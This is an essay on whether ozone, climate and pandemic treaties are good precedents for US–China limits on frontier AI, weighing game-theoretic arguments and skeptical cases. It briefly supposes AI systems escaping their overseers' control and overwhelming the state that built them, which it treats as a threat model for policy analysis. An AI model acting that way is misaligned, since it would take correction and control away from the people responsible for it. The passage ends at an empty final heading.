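# Why ozone, climate and pandemic cooperation may not transfer to AI risk

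## What the ozone, climate and pandemic agreements did

Governments have tried several times to manage a danger that no country can deal with alone. They phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, they meet every year to negotiate over greenhouse gases, and they have common rules for reporting outbreaks of disease. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these agreements when they argue that rival states, above all the United States and China, should restrain the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Their argument assumes that what made cooperation work on one problem will make it work on another. Critics reply that AI lacks the conditions that made the ozone agreement possible.

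Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people can no longer correct or stop them. This differs from misuse, where a person deliberately directs a system toward harm, and from an ordinary malfunction, which an operator can end by switching the system off. People who call loss of control a shared danger mean that the harm would not stay in the country whose company or army built the system, because software crosses borders easily and the builders could not stop it. On this view, the US and Chinese governments each have a stake in what happens in the other country's AI laboratories, however little they trust each other. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

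### Free riding and the self-enforcing agreement

A shared danger does not by itself produce cooperation. Suppose there are a hundred equal states, and each state that acts with restraint loses 10 units of benefit but gives every state, itself included, 1 unit in added safety. A state that acts alone loses 10 and gains 1. If all hundred act, each gains 100 and loses 10, for a net gain of 90. But a state that does not act while the other ninety-nine do gains 99 and loses nothing. Each state therefore does better by not acting, whatever the others do, and if they all reason this way, they all miss the net gain of 90.

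Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. The problem arises whenever a state would give up more through restraint than it would gain, even though the gain to all states together would be larger than what it gave up. The problem weakens when a few large states each receive a big share of the benefit, so the number of countries that can build frontier models matters for AI.

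No world government can order states to do their part, so a treaty has to make it worthwhile for each state to join and comply. Such a treaty is called a self-enforcing agreement. In the example above, staying out is always worth 9 units more than joining. A penalty on outsiders or a payment to members, if larger than 9 units, would make joining the better choice, provided that the other states would really impose the penalty or make the payment.

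The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, illustrates the mechanism with a dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. WTO rules then allowed the European Union to retaliate, and the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus fruit, to start in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date, so the EU never had to carry out its threat. The United States never contemplated leaving the WTO, because membership was too valuable. Trade runs between pairs of countries, so the injured side can aim its punishment at the offender, but Barrett cautions that nobody can withhold a stable climate from a country that cheats.

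### Ozone: the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, destroy that ozone. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to research the problem and exchange information, but it did not limit any chemicals. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 did set limits, though it initially required only a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs over about twelve years. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it at the outset.

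The parties to the Montreal Protocol turned its cuts into phase-outs and extended it to more chemicals. By 1998, according to Barrett, they had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times, and it was already clear that the treaty would protect the ozone layer nearly as well as any treaty could.

In Barrett's account, several features of the obligations mattered. The protocol limits both production and consumption, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot comply by closing its factories and buying the same chemicals abroad. Developing countries got a slower schedule but must reach the same end point as rich ones, and the cuts are permanent. The treaty also included a ban on trade in the chemicals with countries outside it and a fund for poorer members' costs, which made joining more attractive than staying out.

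The Montreal Protocol has worked about as well as any international agreement. Its 198 parties are every country in the world plus the European Union, and the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. The phase-out also reduced greenhouse gas emissions, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett cites a 2007 calculation that the protocol had by then cut these emissions four times as much as the main climate treaty of the period aimed to.

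In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacements for CFCs that do not deplete ozone but do warm the planet. The amendment requires cuts of 80 to 85 percent, by deadlines between 2036 and 2047 that depend on the group of countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that by October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, almost all had met their initial targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs had peaked in 2023 and fallen in 2024.

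The ozone regime still has unresolved problems. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on a $695 million budget for the fund for 2027 to 2029, about half of it carried over from earlier. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent gas that is more abundant in the atmosphere than countries' reports can explain. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they settled on voluntary data sharing and more analysis. They could not agree on how to set up new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) mentions another unresolved problem from the last full scientific assessment, in 2022, which found that factories using some CFCs as raw material for other products were emitting more than scientists had expected. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

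The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year is an unreliable guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization's ozone bulletin (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole. NOAA and NASA scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century, and they say the 2026 hole would have been larger without the controls.

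### Climate: the framework convention, Kyoto and Paris

Climate diplomacy began in much the same way, with a framework treaty. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992 to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, the United States was the first industrialized country to ratify it, and every country eventually signed. Barrett observes that compliance with the convention is perfect because it does not require countries to cut their emissions.

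The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries for the years 2008 to 2012. The caps averaged about 5 percent below emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Developing countries had no caps. The negotiators meant this as a first step. They intended later agreements to tighten the caps and eventually extend them to every country, and the rising price of emitting to push industry toward other sources of energy.

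Barrett judges a climate treaty by whether it attracts broad participation, gives participants a reason to comply, and achieves both while requiring substantial cuts. A treaty can easily pass two of these tests and still be useless, since one that requires nothing will get full membership and full compliance.

Before Kyoto, a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in world carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. By 2004 emissions had instead risen 32 percent. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet the Toronto target on their own, and none did. Their failure illustrates the free-riding problem, since each country would have paid the whole cost of its cut and received only a small share of the benefit.

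The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Barrett argues that the participation of other countries is less impressive than it looks. China and India joined because it required no cuts from them, and Russia joined because its cap was far above its actual emissions, which had collapsed along with Soviet industry. Russia could sell the surplus, known as "hot air". The following figures from Barrett's article show how far some countries were from their caps in 2005, three years before the caps applied.

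| Country | Kyoto cap (% change from base year) | Actual change by 2005 (%) | Distance from cap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +15 | +53.3 | 38.3 above |
| Canada | −6 | +25.3 | 31.3 above |
| United States (did not ratify) | −7 | +16.3 | 23.3 above |
| Japan | −6 | +6.9 | 12.9 above |
| United Kingdom | −12.5 | −14.8 | 2.3 below |
| Russia | 0 | −28.7 | 28.7 below |
| Ukraine | 0 | −54.7 | 54.7 below |

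These figures leave out forests and land use, which would change the results for some countries. Spain's cap was its share of a joint European limit, so Spain could exceed it without breaking the treaty.

The Kyoto Protocol was weakly enforced. A country that exceeded its emissions cap was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent. But the next period's caps needed that country's consent, so it could insist on a cap generous enough to cancel out what Barrett calls a "phantom" penalty. The EU's threat over steel, by contrast, did not depend on the consent of the country being punished.

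On substantial cuts, Barrett calculated that world emissions would have kept rising even with full membership and perfect compliance. The three requirements also conflicted with one another. After the United States stayed out, Canada and Japan would ratify only if they received generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb, so keeping them in the treaty meant requiring smaller emissions cuts from them.

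Barrett was writing in 2008, when the commitment period had barely begun, and the outcome was odder than the table suggests. Canada withdrew from the protocol in 2011. The other countries with caps formally met them, helped by a recession, the former communist countries' surplus allowances ("hot air") and credits that some bought abroad. World emissions kept rising. Barrett had warned that complying by using hot air might not reduce emissions at all, so formal compliance does little to show that Kyoto passed the third test.

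The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated caps with pledges that each country writes for itself. Countries renew their pledges every five years and report on their progress, but there is no penalty for missing a pledge. The common goal is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Nearly every country joined, including China and India, because each government could decide how much to offer.

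Governments have pledged too little. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that the world will exceed 1.5°C of warming. To limit the excess and return to 1.5°C by 2100, emissions would have to fall 18 percent from 2025 levels by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. The new pledges, if governments carried them out in full, would cut emissions by 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) independently estimates 2.7°C and finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years.

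It seems fair to call the climate treaties a partial failure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, a timeline of the negotiations, concludes that leaders have failed to slow the rise in temperature. UNEP's findings support a milder judgment. Fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago, solar and wind power have exceeded even optimistic forecasts, and there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the treaties and how much to cheaper technology.

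The United States has also begun to withdraw from the climate agreements. It left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). It is also the first country to announce that it will leave the 1992 convention. It gave formal notice on 27 February 2026, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, so in December 2026 it is still a party (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). The US government sent no official delegation to the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, but US lawmakers and governors attended and promised that their country would rejoin Paris (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026). A treaty that a major emitter can leave after one election and rejoin after another gives other countries a weak basis for long-term plans.

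### Pandemics: the Health Regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

Agreements on disease mostly require states to share information and medicines rather than to stop doing something. The main agreement is the International Health Regulations, which took their present form in 2005 and bind nearly every country. Each state must be able to detect outbreaks, and must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event could become an international emergency. WHO can then declare an emergency and recommend measures, but it cannot enter a country without its consent or punish one that fails to report.

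Cooperation through WHO has a mixed record. Countries working through it eradicated smallpox, the only human disease ever wiped out, and WHO (2026) also lists progress against polio, HIV, Ebola and malaria among its achievements. But the smallpox campaign was a vaccination program that left every participant better off, and it ended decades before the present Regulations. When COVID-19 tested those Regulations, many governments closed their borders against WHO's advice, and rich countries bought up the early vaccine supply.

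That experience led to the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025. It is not yet in force, because countries cannot begin to ratify it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous pathogen would hand over samples and genetic data, and manufacturers would in return set aside part of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs.

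Negotiators originally had until May 2026 to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). A seventh round of talks ended that July without a breakthrough, according to AFP's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026). A ninth opened on 2 November. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the negotiators' disagreements. African states insist that access and benefits stand on an equal footing. They propose that pathogen samples and data stay with the country or region of origin, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access to them. Some participants doubt the value of this requirement, since companies may get the genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate answered that traceability makes countries willing to share: "Countries will share rapidly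 and confidently when they can see what comes back." In mid-November, the negotiators recommitted to their new target, the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Self-enforcement is also the main difficulty for pandemic agreements, which depend on an exchange. A country that reports an outbreak promptly risks travel bans and lost trade, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Without a credible promise of something in return, it has reason to delay.

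The United States is also outside this effort, having completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US Department of Health and Human Services blames the organization's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its susceptibility to political influence from member states. The US government has stopped funding WHO, recalled its own staff and begun to replace WHO programs with direct arrangements with other countries. WHO replied that the decision makes both the United States and the world less safe.

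### What the dispute about AI turns on

Past cooperation therefore offers three different precedents. Ozone cooperation succeeded, climate cooperation partly failed, and pandemic cooperation has a mixed record, with its newest treaty still on hold. The same governments negotiated all three, often in the same years, so general goodwill or distrust between states cannot explain the difference. The United States has left the WHO and the Paris Agreement and is withdrawing from the climate convention, but it remains a party to the Montreal Protocol.

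The treaties' results depended partly on how well each dealt with free riding. Barrett attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its design, and warns that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. But Barrett also grants that the starting conditions were "unusually favourable", and skeptics of the AI comparison build on that concession by pointing to four conditions. The danger was measurable. States gave up little of strategic value, meaning military, economic or political advantage over rivals. Substitutes with most of the benefit of CFCs but without the danger were available or soon would be. And outside scientists could check who was complying.

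## The case that these agreements are a precedent for AI

Some people who cite these agreements as precedents for AI claim only that governments can limit a profitable technology. Others claim that the United States and China have a reason to limit advanced AI however much they distrust each other. The second claim would be much more informative if true, but it also needs much more support.

### Proof of possibility

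Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) as a threat to human survival. The institute has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it for now. People often tell Scher that banning AI research is impossible. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) replies that governments have done similar things before, and cites the US–Soviet nuclear treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol.

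One example is enough to refute the claim that something is impossible, but it does not show that a repeat is likely. Scher accepts this and warns the audience not to conclude that a treaty on AI would be normal or easy. Scher also lists differences that make such a treaty harder: private companies build AI, it becomes more useful as it becomes more dangerous, and many people do not yet see it as dangerous. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, while the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. These figures measure different things, but the gap is still very large.

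*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses older treaties mainly as drafting models. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they say the political will does not exist. So these precedents help governments write a treaty once they want one.

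The older treaties are incomplete even as a drafting model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nine of them, including the Vienna Convention, the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, to see how an AI agreement might end. None sets out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse, and they mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. That did not matter for CFCs, which nobody planned to bring back, but most AI proposals would lift the limits once developers can proceed safely. Finke also observes that AI poses a danger like that of nuclear or biological weapons, while limiting it requires an economic sacrifice like that of environmental rules. If so, negotiators would have to borrow from both kinds of treaty.

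### A common interest between rivals

Two states can oppose each other on almost everything and still both want to avoid a particular disaster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this to the United States and China. Neither country gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence, so each benefits when the other's systems become safer, even while trying to build better systems of its own.

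Rendall and colleagues draw a parallel with the permissive action link, a lock that hinders unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. During the Cold War, the United States shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union. It did not have to trust the Soviet government, because making Soviet weapons harder for a rogue officer to fire made Americans safer too. Rendall and colleagues expect the same logic to hold for alignment research, the search for ways to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

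The parallel holds well for sharing safety methods but only weakly for accepting limits, because neither superpower gave up any warheads when it learned to lock them. Even sharing may be harder with AI, since a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Rendall and colleagues themselves think joint safety research might succeed where attempts to restrict AI fail.

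Jake Sullivan, who tried to preserve the American lead in AI as US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, also holds this view. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that the two governments must talk about the dangers precisely because they compete so intensely. The dangers he lists include terrorists with AI-designed weapons, military systems that start a war by accident and, further ahead, a powerful AI that pursues aims its creators never intended.

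A Chinese-led version appears in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and most of the contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes. They argue that AI risks cross borders, that no country can contain them alone and that none will escape them. They then look for institutions to learn from:

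- The International Atomic Energy Agency combines inspections with technical help.
- The UN's climate science panel gives governments repeated assessments of an uncertain danger.
- The World Health Organization runs a system for reporting outbreaks quickly.
- Trade, aviation and shipping bodies settle disputes, set common standards and investigate accidents.

The ozone treaties are not among their models, and they conclude that AI governance cannot simply copy any existing institution. Their idea of the common interest is also broader than Sullivan's, since it includes a fair share of AI's benefits for poorer countries. They also criticize export controls, which the United States has used to slow China's progress. Two governments could therefore agree that they share a common interest but disagree about what it requires.

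*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished, finds agreement on four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. It describes them as catastrophic for all the major powers at once. That seems right for an engineered pandemic or loss of control, but it is less convincing for cyberattacks and manipulation, which a state can direct at its rival. The commentary also concedes that loss of control is the most debated of the four, so governments agree least about the danger that would best support the argument.

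### The argument from self-destruction

A common interest did not stop emissions from rising, because countries could free ride. Some advocates of restraint reply that superintelligence is different, because the state that builds it may destroy itself. The fullest statement comes from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and reason as follows:

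1. A state would race because it expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, meaning the power to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival.
2. A system with that much power could also overwhelm the state that built it, if that state lost control.
3. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast. If they grew slowly, rivals could catch up or attack the project before it was finished.
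4. Fast growth leaves little time to work out how to control the system. A race makes this worse, because states shift money and people from safety to speed.
5. The conditions that make the prize worth racing for therefore also make it likely to ruin the winner.

Katzke and Futerman claim that loss of control is both more likely and more harmful if the case for racing is correct, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. They add that a race could provoke a war, and that even a controlled superintelligence could give a few people enough power to end democracy in the country that built it.

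With climate change, a country that burns coal keeps the whole benefit and suffers a small share of the harm, whereas a state that lost control of a superintelligence would suffer with everyone else and never receive the benefit. But a single uncontrolled superintelligence could do all the damage, while one country's emissions do only part of it, so restraint by every state but one might achieve nothing.

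The free-riding problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma" instead. In their illustration, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better to race if it expects its rival to race, since 1 is better than 0, but to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, since 10 is better than 2.

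With these numbers, restraint requires very little trust. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. But the numbers are invented, and another example from the same paper leads to the opposite choice. In that example, the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the US government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build.

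*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad loss of control would have to be for restraint to make sense. In its model, two states each choose either to race or to pause and make their systems safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and, if the winner takes everything, 0 to its rival. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. Suppose the states are evenly matched, and racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) and pausing is worth 0.5. The two are equal when *C* is about 1.6, and pausing is better when *C* is higher.

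Below that value, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, their formulas imply that each state pauses if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser of a safe race still got 0.3, because some of the benefits spread, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Anyone who thinks loss of control means human extinction would presumably put *C* well above 9. But the model makes pausing look attractive, since a state that pauses takes no risk of catastrophe from its own system and may still reach superintelligence first. In some cases, the model also predicts that the leading state will pause while the one behind races to overtake it.

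The argument from self-destruction works only if leaders believe that the danger is real and that it applies to their own project as well as their rival's. Roussel and colleagues think that belief is spreading, and cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. But the US government actions on their list date from the Biden administration, and Rendall and colleagues write that the next administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss the danger as science fiction until there is concrete evidence. Even leaders who believe in the danger might prefer it to losing. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed a preference for the risk of nuclear war over defeat.

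The argument also depends on the danger coming from the same systems that give a state its advantage. Katzke and Futerman assume that it does, because they expect superintelligence to bring a sudden, decisive lead. They acknowledge that less powerful AI could strengthen a country gradually as it spreads through the economy. A government could therefore accept their whole argument and keep building more capable systems, intending to stop just short of superintelligence. The best reply is that nobody knows where the dangerous point lies. Scher compares continued development to driving toward a cliff in fog. This is a reason to stop early, but stopping early would mean states giving up systems that may be both useful and safe, which looks more like the sacrifice in climate policy.

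### China as an obstacle, and the number of builders

Many Americans who reject restraint on AI say that China would never agree to it. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner recalls hearing the same about emissions. China refused binding targets for years and helped wreck the 2009 Copenhagen summit, and many campaigners saw it as a delayer or saboteur. It now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. This change shows that writing off a major country early can be a serious mistake. The campaigner does not suggest trusting China without verification, since it is still the largest emitter and its plans remain inadequate.

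China's record on solar power, though, suggests only that China will cooperate when it benefits from doing so. Building a solar industry brought it exports and energy security, so it did not have to sacrifice much. That record doesn't show whether China would accept a limit on something it wants.

Observers also disagree about what China wants from AI. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that it is racing to superintelligence, and they quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people linked to the United States created almost all of the race narrative. They warn that the narrative could come true if China begins to believe it. But Roussel and colleagues report that critics of a ban point to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. That roadmap is a company's plan rather than government policy, though many Americans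 would say the same of their own laboratories' plans.

Cooperation on AI may also be easier because few states can build frontier systems. Katzke and Futerman think that only countries with AI laboratories, large data centers and chip factories could build the first superintelligence, which leaves the United States, its allies and perhaps China. In the earlier example of a hundred equal states, each gave up 10 units by holding back and gained only 1. If two equal states shared the same 100 units of safety, each would gain 50 from its own restraint, so it would hold back even if the other did not. This comparison makes AI cooperation look too easy, because it leaves out the advantage a state gains over its rival by racing, but it shows why having fewer states helps.

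Several authors expect other countries to follow the United States and China. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* predicts this for a treaty that would restrict development only when models come close to posing a global threat. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by both countries could attract nearly every other state by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions. Finke expects members to press outsiders to join, because a dangerous system anywhere would threaten the members.

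The number may not stay small. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Roussel and colleagues model only two players because computing power and talent are concentrated, but they suspect that more players would make restraint harder. An agreement between two governments could therefore provide time to enroll the others, but not permanent safety.

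### What governments would do if these arguments were right

The arguments lead to different predictions, so governments' behavior can help to show which of them is right.

| Argument | What governments would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of possibility | Little until leaders want limits, then adapt the rules of older treaties | Governments want limits but cannot design workable ones |
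| Common interest | Keep competing, but exchange warnings and safety methods | Rivals withhold safety information that would cost them little to share |
| Self-destruction | Hold back once each side expects the other to do so | A government that believes in the danger, and trusts its rival to hold back, races anyway |
| China wrongly written off | China accepts obligations that also serve its interests | China rejects even those |
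| Few builders | The United States and China agree first, and others join | Other countries reach the frontier before they join |

Those who argue from a common interest generally expect cooperation to start with small steps. GCSP's commentary notes that rules for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew out of narrow, practical measures. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes regular exchanges between government technical experts, with red lines and restrictions on releases only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. If the self-destruction argument is right, governments could move faster, because changing what each expects of the other would be enough to change what both do.

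US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given some support to both views. In May 2026 he said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, the kind of narrow cooperation that a common interest would produce. But on 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress, he ruled out a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A government in a trust dilemma would say this if it expected its rival to race, but so would a government that intended to race anyway. The two would behave differently only if China offered a pause that the United States could verify.

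## The case that they are the wrong precedent, and the comparison with arms control

People who reject the ozone comparison accept that the Montreal Protocol worked, but they argue that a precedent carries over to a new case only if the causes of its success are present there too. If governments gave up CFCs because the danger was measurable, the sacrifice was small, substitutes were close at hand and compliance was easy to check, then their success is weak evidence about a technology for which none of this is true.

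This objection removes a reason to expect an AI agreement to succeed, but it does not show that one would fail, since other causes might lead to success. It also depends on knowing which features of the ozone case made that agreement succeed. If the treaty's design mattered as much as Barrett believes, negotiators could copy it even where they could not reproduce the circumstances.

### A fast problem without consensus

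In *Architecture Without an Architect*, an October review of a book on AI governance, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol as proof that governments sometimes act swiftly, and climate change as a warning. Climate change is a slow crisis with a fairly clear scientific consensus, yet action remains difficult. AI is moving fast, with no consensus and even less willingness to coordinate. If governments have achieved so little on climate with decades to act and broad agreement among scientists, one would expect them to achieve less on AI, where they have neither.

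Chesterman also believes that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. In an earlier Just Security essay, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Chesterman observed that governments negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency while people still felt the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI had produced no comparably visceral evidence of its destructive power.

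These are broad patterns, and Chesterman does not test them. The climate case shows that scientific consensus is not enough for action, but it does not show that action requires consensus. Not every weapons ban has followed a disaster, either. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban, so it is weak evidence about AI.

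The blogger act65 (2025) offers one explanation of why speed might matter. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that cooperation on fishing or emissions gets easier with time, because the damage becomes visible, cheating becomes less rewarding as the resource runs down, and countries deal with one another often enough to punish cheats. None of these conditions may hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its value does not run down with use, rivals cannot easily see how far ahead a laboratory is, and the first to build it might win for good. The climate record only modestly supports the claim that cooperation gets easier with time, since pledges still fall far short after three decades of talks. The blogger also concedes that the race would lose its appeal if the racers expected to lose control of what they built.

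### The limits of regulating frontier development

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, gives a fuller version of the skeptical case. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper from the Hoover Institution, separates two tasks. Governments can regulate how people use AI inside their own countries, and many already do. Limiting the development of more capable systems worldwide is much harder, for three reasons:

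- **Verification.** Models are software, and Koonin expects outsiders to have little to inspect.
- **Self-interest.** Countries keep agreements when compliance is cheap and break them when it is not.
- **Beneficial applications.** Limits on AI would mean giving up better medicine, weather forecasts and harvests, so voters would not tolerate them for long.

Koonin finds the climate record sobering and expects AI to be harder still, because countries would have a military reason to cheat as well as an incentive to free ride. A country that cuts emissions alone loses money, but one that limits AI alone may fall behind an adversary in intelligence, cyber operations and weapons. Koonin expects the temptation to cheat to grow as AI becomes more decisive in war. Compliance would also be uneven, because outsiders can observe an open society more easily than an authoritarian state.

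Koonin's rule about cheap compliance may also explain the Montreal Protocol, which the paper does not discuss. The protocol fits the rule if giving up CFCs cost governments little. Koonin's claim about verification is weaker. He writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. That may be true of smaller models, but training frontier models takes large data centers full of specialized chips.

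Koonin still favors narrow agreements where the harm is severe and the legitimate uses are few. The candidates are AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The template is the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which can catch dangerous sequences at the companies that make the DNA. Such agreements would address misuse and some military accidents, but they would do little about loss of control because they would not limit how capable general-purpose models become.

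### Eight comparisons with weapons

Koonin compares AI with weapons as well as with emissions. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, makes a more systematic comparison with weapons. It rates AI and three kinds of weapons on eight dimensions that affect how easily states can agree on limits. The ratings are Dasdan's own qualitative judgments.

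| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Convergence of military and economic motives | Mainly military, beside a large civilian industry | Mainly military, beside a civilian power sector | Military and economic together |
| Separating civilian from military use | Possible to a limited degree | Possible to a limited degree; uranium enrichment partly observable | Not possible |
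| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Observable materials | Difficult; large-scale computing partly observable |
| Cost to reputation | High | Mixed, since the weapons also bring prestige | Low, since leadership brings prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and using existing systems |
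| Time for a treaty | Decades | Decades | Possibly less |

Dasdan concludes that AI compares unfavorably on most dimensions. In Dasdan's view, the most important barrier is that military and economic AI are inseparable. A country that restricted one would have to restrict the other, which would greatly reduce its productivity.

The tally exaggerates the difference somewhat. The first three rows are not independent obstacles, because they all reflect the fact that the same AI serves armies and businesses. The last row compares a historical interval with a guess. Seventy-eight years passed between the first large-scale use of poison gas in 1915 and the convention that banned chemical weapons, but nobody knows how long governments will have between credible evidence that an AI system is dangerous and that system's deployment.

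In two respects, AI also looks easier to control than a weapon that governments have banned. Frontier AI is harder to start developing than chemical or biological weapons, and outsiders can observe some large-scale computing, whereas the biological weapons treaty has no inspections. But that treaty is not an encouraging model, because the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

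### Arms control as the closer precedent

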